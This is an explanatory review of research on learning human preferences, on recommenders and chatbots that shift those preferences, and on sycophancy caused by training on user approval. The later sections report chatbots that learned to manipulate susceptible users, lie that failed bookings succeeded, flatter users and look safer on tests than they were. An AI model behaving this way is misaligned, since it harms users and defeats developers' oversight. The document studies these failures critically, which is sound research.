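Listing every human bias in advance would be difficult. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from examples of behaviour. This sometimes led to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But to make the planner learnable, they had to replace exact planning with an approximation that a computer could adjust during training, and the approximation lost far more accuracy than learning the planner gained. They recommended combining learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases.

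Better approximations could reduce that loss, but even a planner that fitted behaviour perfectly would have a reversed counterpart. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a promising method in which the learned planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to a systematically irrational person. This starting point acts as a normative assumption, because training begins near explanations in which people roughly pursue what they want.

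Researchers can test methods like these in simulations because they choose the simulated person's reward function and can compare the inferred one with it. *Human irrationality* (2021) uses simulated irrational behaviour to measure how much worse the inference becomes when a system has the wrong model of a person's bias. Researchers cannot check an inference about a real person in this way because they do not know that person's reward function.

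A narrow assumption about what someone wants can make exact inference possible. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers a person who makes yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and trades one kind of mistake against another. Suppose a doctor treats a patient whenever the chance of disease is above 20%. If M is the harm of missing the disease and N is the harm of needless treatment, the expected harms are equal at that threshold, so 0.2 × M = 0.8 × N. The doctor therefore considers a missed case four times as bad as a needless treatment.

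Uncertain cases make this trade-off easier to identify. If every patient had a 1% or a 99% chance of disease, an observer would learn little about where the threshold lay. The analysis also shows that uncertain cases can reveal someone's exact preferences even if she does not decide optimally. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann because the framework specifies in advance that her preferences are a trade-off between two kinds of mistake, so it would not apply to a doctor who wanted to make as many mistakes as possible.

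### Speech, regret and shared judgements

The late-night viewer might say at breakfast that she wishes she had gone to bed. Her remark alone does not settle which explanation is right, because the policy in the theorem covers everything she does, including what she says. To treat the remark as evidence, an observer has to assume that she is trying to tell the truth and knows what she wants.

Inferring preferences from regret also requires an assumption. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. His regret is evidence against a preference for smoking if regret indicates a mistake, but people also regret reasonable bets that they lost.

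People nevertheless agree on many explanations of behaviour. Evans and colleagues showed 120 participants the walks to the café and the doughnut shop, after two earlier walks had suggested that the agent preferred the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. The participants shared the model's assumptions, but this doesn't prove the assumptions correct.

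In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong calls value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". People usually agree, for example, that someone is angry or that being drunk impairs judgement. He proposes extracting the assumptions behind this agreement and giving them to the value learner.

Language models may make this easier. They train on text in which people explain and criticise each other's behaviour, so they have probably absorbed many of the same assumptions. A model would probably say that the woman ate the cake because she likes it, not that she loves fruit and is anti-rational. But it would also have absorbed people's errors and disagreements about what is irrational, and someone would still have to decide which judgements to trust.

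A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that the way people infer each other's preferences is just as hard to identify as the preferences themselves. When someone calls a friend weak-willed, an observer has to separate the speaker's standards from the speaker's mistakes in applying them, which is the original problem again. The commenter also worried that a system could learn someone's current opinion of what another person wants, even if the holder of that opinion would change it after more thought.

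Armstrong proposes looking at the process that produces behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. In his example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one possible hand would beat hers, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems so confident.

Her decision is the same in both cases, but the programs that produce it could differ. One program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below half. Someone who could read the program would know which Alice was playing. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it covers only what can be learned from the policy.

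The parts of a brain aren't labelled, so an observer would still need assumptions about what they mean. For example, when one person imagines what another wants, her brain may represent his likes and dislikes as well as her own, and the observer has to tell which are which. Armstrong concedes that neuroscience is still far from being able to do this.

The commenter's objection refutes any claim to have derived preferences from data without assumptions. It weakens Armstrong's practical proposal less, because everyone who interprets another person already relies on assumptions they cannot prove. These assumptions work best where people agree, as they do about drunkenness. They help less with the late-night viewer, because people who share most of their assumptions could still disagree about whether she is making a mistake.

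The same difficulty arises when a system influences the person it observes. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss manipulative adverts that lead people to buy a product. A buyer may be rational and want the product once she has seen the advert, or her reward function may have stayed the same and the advert made her act against it. Both explanations predict the purchase, so sales records alone cannot show whether the advert changed what she wants.

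## How a system can change the preferences it learns from

Even if an observer solved that problem and knew exactly what the buyer wanted before and after she saw the advert, they would still have to decide which set of wants a system should serve when the advert itself had produced the second. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this question by assuming that a person's reward function is known at every moment and that the system's actions can change it.

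In one example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then eats badly and feels content about it, which would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

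### Adding the person's state to the model

Researchers usually model a system's decisions as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over some number of steps, called the horizon (H). The reward function stays the same during these steps.

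A Dynamic Reward MDP adds a cognitive state, θ, which covers anything in the person that affects how she evaluates what happens, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

the probability that action a, taken in state s with the person in cognitive state θ, leads to s′ and θ′. Each cognitive state also has its own reward function, R_θ. For the late-night viewer, s might include the time and the videos in her queue, a is the next recommendation, and θ includes how much she likes watching. The same video could be worth 5 to her in one cognitive state and −5 in another.

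Because θ is so broad, a person's reward function can change even when her values do not. Carroll and colleagues define the reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from her at the time, and existing methods also pick up hunger, false beliefs and biases. Someone who turns down a second breakfast may have the same tastes as an hour ago but be less hungry. Carroll and colleagues would prefer not to count such cases as changes in reward, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate them from changes in preference.

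### The conspiracy example

Bob uses a system that can either do nothing or show him conspiracy theories. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to or stays in his natural state.

| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

In his natural state, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them. Once he believes them, he wants to keep seeing them even if he stops believing. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, and Carroll and colleagues call such situations normatively ambiguous.

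Suppose the system scores each step by Bob's cognitive state at that step, and he starts in his natural state. Doing nothing scores 10 per step. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 the first time and 100 every time after that, for a total of 100H − 200 over H steps. Doing nothing scores higher over one step (10 versus −100) and two steps (20 versus 0), but showing him conspiracy theories scores higher over three (100 versus 30). For any horizon longer than two steps, the best-scoring policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way.

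### Scoring by current, initial or final preferences

The result depends on which Bob does the scoring. This table gives the totals over three steps.

| Preferences used for scoring | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Current, starting from natural | 30 | 100 |
| Initial, if he starts natural | 30 | −300 |
| Initial, if he starts influenced | −300 | 300 |
| Final, starting from natural | 30 | 300 |

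Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement come closest to scoring by current preferences, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. A defender of this approach could say that, if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist because his later satisfaction outweighs his earlier objection. This assumes that the influenced Bob's 100 and the natural Bob's −100 are on the same scale and can meaningfully be added. If not, the natural Bob could lower his score to −1,000 to block the change, the influenced Bob could raise his own in reply, and this could go on indefinitely.

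Scoring by current preferences can even favour an action that the person opposes in every cognitive state. In another example, a person in his original state values the system doing nothing at 5 and influencing him at 0. Once influenced, he values doing nothing at 25 and influence at 20. He prefers that the system do nothing in both states, but three steps of inaction earn 15, while influencing him twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains by moving him to a state in which he scores both options higher.

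Scoring by initial preferences protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. Carroll and colleagues associate this approach with learning a reward model once and then training a system to maximise it over long interactions. But if developers learn the model while Bob is a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one. If he drifted back to his natural state by chance, the system would influence him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences could also encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. Retraining the model periodically may not help, because by then the person may repeat the preference that the system has kept in place.

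A fixed standard doesn't always keep people as they were, either. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing poetry, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life and value each further step of it at −10. An assistant that scores by his initial preferences motivates him to become a poet and keeps him one, because it gives no weight to his later unhappiness. An assistant that scores by his current preferences leaves him alone. Someone who thinks achievement matters more than contentment might still favor Derek's initial preferences.

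Scoring a system by people's final preferences gives it the most freedom to influence them, because the score ignores what they wanted beforehand. Even over a single step, the system earns 100 for showing Bob conspiracy theories and 10 for doing nothing, because Bob judges the result after he has come to believe them. Carroll and colleagues compare this to RLHF, in which raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer can score well by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Researchers have since studied this problem in chatbots.

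These comparisons with existing systems are approximate. Carroll and colleagues call them the closest matches under simplifying assumptions, and they list RLHF for language models both under final preferences and under objectives with a one-step horizon.

They also show that the payoffs alone cannot determine which preferences should count. In a second story with exactly the same payoffs, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once energised she is glad of it and wants to be nudged in future, even when tired. Many people who would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories would let the trainer nudge Diana. A critic could reply that the model leaves out the relevant difference, such as whether the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that more information would help, but they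 doubt that developers could capture everything relevant in a reward function for a system as open-ended as a social media feed.

### Influence without intention

To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction baseline, which is how the person's reward function would have developed had the system done nothing throughout. A policy π influences the person if

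P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop),

where π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. The comparison is with how she would have changed, so a system can influence someone by keeping her the same. If the viewer would have tired of cooking videos by spring, an app that keeps her interested in them has influenced her.

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy under it influences the person. If even one optimal policy leaves her development unchanged, there is no incentive in this sense. The definition covers both good and bad influence, so a language tutor whose best policy makes a student enjoy reading also has an influence incentive.

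A system can change people's preferences without intending to manipulate them. Suppose developers reward a system only for acting as randomly as possible. Its random actions might still change people's preferences, and if every optimal policy changes them, the objective creates an influence incentive. Under earlier definitions by Everitt and colleagues, this would be a side effect, because changing people doesn't help the system score better. Carroll and colleagues include side effects in their definition because these can also do harm.

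Even when changing people raises the score, as it does with Bob, the designers may never have thought about it. An engagement-maximising recommender has to predict how users will respond later, including how their tastes will change. If one sequence of recommendations changes users so that they click more, training can favour that sequence even if no one wrote a rule about preferences.

The baseline is harder to apply to a real feed, which has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a site that ranked posts by upvotes would probably show it. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. Using an empty screen or a chronological list as the baseline would change the conclusion about whether the same feed had influenced its users.

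### How far ahead the system looks

Changing the training horizon can affect a system's influence on users' preferences in three ways. One is by changing what the system can learn to do. If changing a user's tastes takes ten steps, a system can learn to do it only if it is trained over at least ten steps.

A longer horizon can also give the gains from influence time to outweigh the early losses. Suppose the app recommends a serial that the viewer finds dull at first. She watches 10 minutes less than usual on each of the first three nights, then 2 minutes more than usual every night after that, because she has acquired a taste for it. Recommending the serial loses 22 minutes of viewing over a week, breaks even after 18 nights, and gains 24 minutes over 30 nights.

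Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers a finite model with two cognitive states, in which every action has a predictable result and the person cannot return to her original state once influenced. Suppose some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the change than any policy could earn without it, by some fixed margin. Then every optimal policy influences the person if the system scores by current preferences and the horizon is long enough. The loss from reaching the new state occurs once, while the gain recurs at every step and eventually exceeds it.

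The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so influence can also increase the long-term objective in cases it doesn't cover, such as Bob's, where the person can return to his natural state. The theorem also doesn't show that a real training process would find the influencing policy, or that the change would be bad for the person. It does mean developers cannot assume a long-term objective is safe just because changing people reduces engagement at first.

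A longer horizon can also make a system account for harms that appear later. Clickbait attracts more engagement than ordinary news at first, but it leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, and they engage less afterwards. A system that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait because the loss of trust comes later. Such a system has an influence incentive even though it does no planning, and extending the horizon can remove that incentive. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, a system that plans for a session of fixed length might still serve clickbait as the last item, when there is no later engagement to lose.

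These effects can combine so that influencing a person earns more reward than leaving her alone only over a middle range of horizons. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the system earns 1 per step if it leaves the person alone. If it influences her, it earns −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time. Over five steps, influence earns 4 and leaving her alone earns 5. Influence earns more from 6 steps, where the totals are 10 and 6, to 15 steps, where they are 19 and 15. At 16 steps it earns less again, 15 against 16. Lengthening the horizon from 5 to 10 would therefore create an incentive to influence her, and lengthening it from 10 to 20 would remove it. With several kinds of influence, the same change could remove one incentive and create another. For example, a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might be long enough to create an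 incentive to addict users.

It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. Suppose a company trains a model to predict how long a viewer's whole session will last after each recommendation, and the app picks one video at a time, always the one with the highest prediction. YouTube used session watch time in this way in 2016. Each time the company retrains the model on new sessions, the predictions reflect what the app now recommends later in the session. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as explicit long-term planning. Real recommenders meet these conditions only roughly, since audiences change and companies also filter videos and add variety. Still, an engineer who checked only that the app chose one video at a time could badly underestimate how far ahead it looks.

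### Simulated recommenders

Two years earlier, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues had simulated how different recommenders would affect the same group of users (*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, 2022). Each simulated user has a list of numbers describing her tastes, and each item has a matching list describing its features. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the item's value to her. At each step the recommender offers a set of items, she chooses one, and her tastes may change. The rules for these changes came from earlier work by Bernheim and colleagues.

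The researchers compared a recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement with a myopic one, which aimed only at immediate engagement. The long-term recommender drove users' preferences towards a single point, and the myopic one did the same to a lesser degree. The baseline recommender picked items at random, to approximate having no recommender. Under it, preferences stayed fairly diffuse and drifted in the opposite direction.

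To measure the shift, the researchers compared how much users valued the items they chose with how much they would have valued those items if their tastes had developed under the baseline. If a user values ten videos at 8 each, but would have valued them at 5 each after random recommendations, the total difference is 30. By their evaluation, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than a recommender penalised for shifting preferences. A large difference is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove harm.

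A company would want to detect such shifts before releasing a new recommender, when it has data only from old ones. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on users' past choices to estimate their current tastes and predict their next choice. They then had the model simulate a choice under the new recommender, added that choice to the user's history, and repeated the process to forecast how the user's tastes would change. In tests on simulated users, these forecasts were almost as accurate as forecasts made with the true rules of preference change. But the method requires an assumption about how tastes produce choices, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem still applies. The researchers also programmed the simulated users' tastes to change, so the results don't show how easily a recommender can change real people's tastes.

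### Experiments with people

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 American participants in total. In the first three, each participant started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose from four recommendations after each video, watching up to five videos in all. The recommendations came from YouTube's own network, but the researchers adjusted the mix so that three of the four took the same side as the video just watched in the slanted condition, and two did in the balanced condition.

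The slant changed what people watched. Liberals given slanted recommendations chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals given balanced ones, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. The slant also changed how long some moderates stayed on the site. In one experiment, moderates who began with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer if their recommendations were slanted, a large difference when the average was 23 minutes. In another, those who began with a conservative video spent 4.9 minutes less on the site.

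Their political attitudes hardly moved. Liu and colleagues measured attitudes on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and each experiment could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04. A shift of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one level on every five-point question. Most comparisons showed no significant effect. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who began with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

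The fourth experiment tested the idea of a rabbit hole, in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The increase had no detectable effect on their attitudes, though whether the videos were liberal or conservative had a modest effect on moderates.

The difference between choices and attitudes matters for value learning. If people had clicked at random, the slanted menu would have moved their choices by about 12 points, at least as much as they actually moved. A system that learned from these clicks without allowing for the menu could conclude that conservatives had come to want more conservative videos. People favoured their own side slightly more than chance would predict, but they did so in both conditions.

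A 23-minute session can be long enough to reveal influence. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the journal *PNAS* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. Some of these brief exposures had clear effects, including political videos averaging 52 seconds. Liu and colleagues' own experiments also found that the opening video affected moderates, so the method could pick up some persuasion. The results therefore count against the claim that slanted recommendations quickly change most viewers' minds on these two issues.

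Short sessions reveal much less about slow change. If one session shifted attitudes by 0.005, these experiments would probably miss it. Twenty such shifts would add up to 0.1 if none faded, but a single session can't show whether they would fade. Liu and colleagues also cannot rule out effects on a small, susceptible group, on other topics, or from earlier versions of YouTube's algorithm.

The experiments also did not test an influence incentive directly. The researchers set the slant in advance, and the recommendations did not adapt to each person's history or change to increase her engagement. A system trained on engagement, by contrast, can discover which recommendations change people in the ways that most increase engagement. The experiments also mainly measured opinions about public policy, but a recommender could give someone a lasting taste for videos about the minimum wage without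 changing her view of it.

Studies of real platforms have produced mixed results. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. They also cite null results from an experiment on Facebook by Nyhan and colleagues in 2023. But an experiment on X did affect hostility between political camps, according to an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, who suggested that changing how much animosity people see has a measurable effect, while changing only the ideological mix often does little. The X experiment ran at the height of the 2024 American election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics, and it also measured only short-term effects.

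A more direct test would assign people to recommenders trained over different time horizons, have them use these for months, and periodically ask what they wanted to watch and whether they were glad to want it. But Liu and colleagues struggled to recruit enough participants even for sessions of 15 to 30 minutes, and they warn that effects smaller than those they could detect may always be hard to identify in controlled experiments.

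## What happens when language models are trained on user approval

Companies that run chatbots can ask users whether they liked an answer. A thumbs-up seems to be better evidence of what a user wants than a click, because the user has read the answer and chosen to rate it. But the answer may have flattered or misled the user before they rated it. Ratings can therefore reward sycophancy, the term researchers use for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

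### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, who gave it good or bad ratings. The researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

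The conversations covered four situations. Some users wanted support for a harmful habit and gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged it. A second group was unsure whether to try something harmful, and a third asked political questions that revealed their own views. A fourth group wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error. These users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings if the chatbot mentioned it.

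Within a few rounds of training, the chatbots learned to encourage harmful habits, leave out risks, agree with extreme political views and claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Training on ratings also increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

In these first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then ran experiments in which only some of the users with harmful habits did so. Even when these made up only 2% of all users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sound advice.

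The table uses invented approval rates to show why training favours this behaviour.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Approval among the susceptible 2% | Approval among the other 98% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 40% | 70% | 69.4% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 90% | 70% | 70.4% |

Targeting scores highest, but by only one percentage point, so a company tracking the average score would see a slight improvement. Standard tests may not reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original model on tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

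Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to add ordinary safety examples to the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the chatbot's test scores and so made it look safer than it was.

The researchers also used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began discouraging users from booking at all, which was harder to detect. In the conversations about harmful habits, the chatbot still learned to behave badly from borderline cases that the filter had let through.

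The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the results don't show how many real people would rate a chatbot this way. Williams and colleagues call one of their four situations unrealistic, but they argue that a small minority of susceptible users would be enough to cause the problem. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. Paid evaluators are harder to target individually because the model usually knows nothing about them.

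The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The chatbots mostly exploited what users already responded to, although they persuaded some undecided users to do something harmful. Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps, which might have given a chatbot more time to change what people wanted, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

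In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update it examines added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

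A modest change in how reward signals are weighted can have a large effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 6 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.9. If it has 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 7. Because RLHF can turn a small difference in score into a near-certain choice, this change could make a model that almost always gave the candid answer almost always give the flattering one.

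OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release of a sycophantic model. The model did well on automated tests, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It had used user approval both to train the model and to judge the result, so the trial was likely to miss the same faults as the training.

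OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed. The company calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI doesn't report an experiment that removed only the ratings. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user trials went well.

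### Whether ratings cause sycophancy or amplify it

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally explains how ratings could make a language model more sycophantic. If raters tend to favour answers that accept the user's premise, the preference model learns to score agreement highly, and training the language model to raise that score can make it agree even with false premises. The proposed correction keeps the model as close as possible to the usual RLHF result without letting it become more sycophantic than it was before RLHF.

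That correction would leave any earlier sycophancy in place, and researchers disagree about how much there is. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, but that the result did not replicate on OpenAI's models of this kind. Ratings may therefore create sycophancy, amplify an existing tendency, or do some of both.

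Even an honest rating can be ambiguous. Someone upset about an argument with her sister may approve of a reply because it comforted her, without wanting the chatbot to say her sister was wrong. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether she wanted comfort or agreement. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that models trained on such approval learn to confuse emotional support with endorsing the user's beliefs.

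### Approval in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this problem in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentic to her values, or her actions do not match those values. Values here are lasting principles that guide someone across situations. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could wrongly convince her that the land is scrub, pressure her into ranking economic growth above conservation, or write a public comment that she submits even though she still knows what she values and the comment misstates her position.

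A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude models rated each relevant conversation as having none, mild, moderate or severe potential in three respects:

- Reality distortion: the chatbot confirms false or doubtful beliefs.
- Value judgement distortion: the user relies on it to decide what is right or wrong.
- Action distortion: the user lets it make or carry out decisions that depend on her values.

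In a validation test, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. This is a lenient standard, since the model could rate a conversation moderate when a person rated it mild and still count as agreeing.

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

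Users usually proposed the false beliefs themselves, such as that someone was spying on them or that they had a divine mission. The chatbot agreed emphatically, and the users built on its agreement. In conversations about relationships, users asked whether a partner was manipulative or whether they should leave, and the chatbot gave confident verdicts.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. In another 0.018%, they appeared to have acted against their values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases of distorted value judgements in this sample. These rates are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message a week later may never tell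 the chatbot.

The researchers studied approval in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when they appeared to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. This is probably because people can mark a chatbot down only for harm they notice. Someone who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, but someone who now believes that her colleagues are spying on her will think the chatbot helped her see the truth.

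How the researchers identified these cases probably contributed to the difference. They counted grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" as evidence that someone had adopted a belief, and expressions of regret as evidence of distorted actions. Grateful users are likely to give good ratings, and regretful users are likely to give bad ones. The result therefore fits the explanation but doesn't test it independently.

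High approval for conversations with potential for disempowerment doesn't show that users liked being harmed. Someone who asks for help with a breakup message may agree with every word of it. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply. A person going through a breakup might approve of any response that is kind, but the pattern held across different subjects, so topic is unlikely to explain all of the high approval.

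The people who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses comments by users, some of whom noticed flattery and began using chatbots only for practical tasks. If such users stop having personal conversations with a chatbot, the remaining ratings will overstate how popular sycophancy is.

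Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, including within the highest-risk subjects. Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause. The increase roughly coincided with new Claude models, but it was gradual. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, and a change in who gives ratings could also have affected the trend.

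### What a preference model rewards

Companies often train chatbots using scores from a preference model, which may not share the biases in users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to elicit disempowering answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each. Another model then judged whether each answer supported disempowerment.

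The researchers had the preference model choose the best answer from progressively larger groups, up to all 32. This simulates stronger training, because a larger group gives the model more chances to select answers it scores highly. The share of disempowering answers among the winners would rise with group size if the model favoured them and fall if it penalised them. The share did not change substantially in either direction. The preference model did not show the strong bias that the users' ratings suggested, but it also provided little protection against disempowering answers.

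The preference model still scored the disempowering answer higher in some cases. In one example, an overwhelmed user with a report to finish hadn't eaten by early afternoon and asked the chatbot to "just decide for me". Both answers recommended eating first. One was a series of orders and scored 0.838. In the other, which scored −0.139, the chatbot said that the user knew the situation best and asked what sounded manageable. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry rule, the preference model predicted that people would choose the orders about 73% of the time.

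The preference model was arguably right here. The user had asked for a decision, and few people would later feel that a chatbot had overridden their values by telling them to have lunch. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself, and that high approval may partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer, but their test still counted the orders as disempowering. They also found that the judging model sometimes rated answers differently when there was no apparent difference between them, which could have hidden a real preference in either direction.

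### Experiments on sycophantic advice

Researchers can randomly assign people to different chatbots to get the comparison that ratings of past conversations lack. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in three experiments with 2,405 American participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that had been set up to be either sycophantic or not.

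After eight exchanges, participants who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the other group did (about 1 point on a seven-point scale). They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship (about half a point on a seven-point scale).

Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier version of the paper that participants also rated its answers 9% higher in quality. Because participants were assigned to a chatbot at random, differences between the people or their problems are unlikely to explain these results. The experiment supports the claim that sycophancy itself can earn approval.

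Nobody could check who was at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have been right to become more confident. The other two experiments used fictional versions of disputes in which Reddit users had judged one person to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being that person and read a single reply. In one experiment, the sycophantic reply made them 62% more convinced that they were right and 28% less willing to repair the relationship. In the other, the figures were 43% and 21%. Neither a warmer tone nor telling participants that a human had written the reply made a significant difference to these effects.

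All of these figures compare a sycophantic response with a more critical one, so some of the difference could be due to critical responses lowering people's confidence. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions, which may differ from what people did afterwards.

Commercial chatbots are often sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

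In an exploratory analysis of the live conversations, the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, and participants may not have noticed the omission. A participant's preference for this chatbot may reflect a considered wish for support, or it may depend on not having heard the other side.

### Liking and wanting over a month

Short experiments can show what people approve of today, but not whether using a chatbot changes what they want. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

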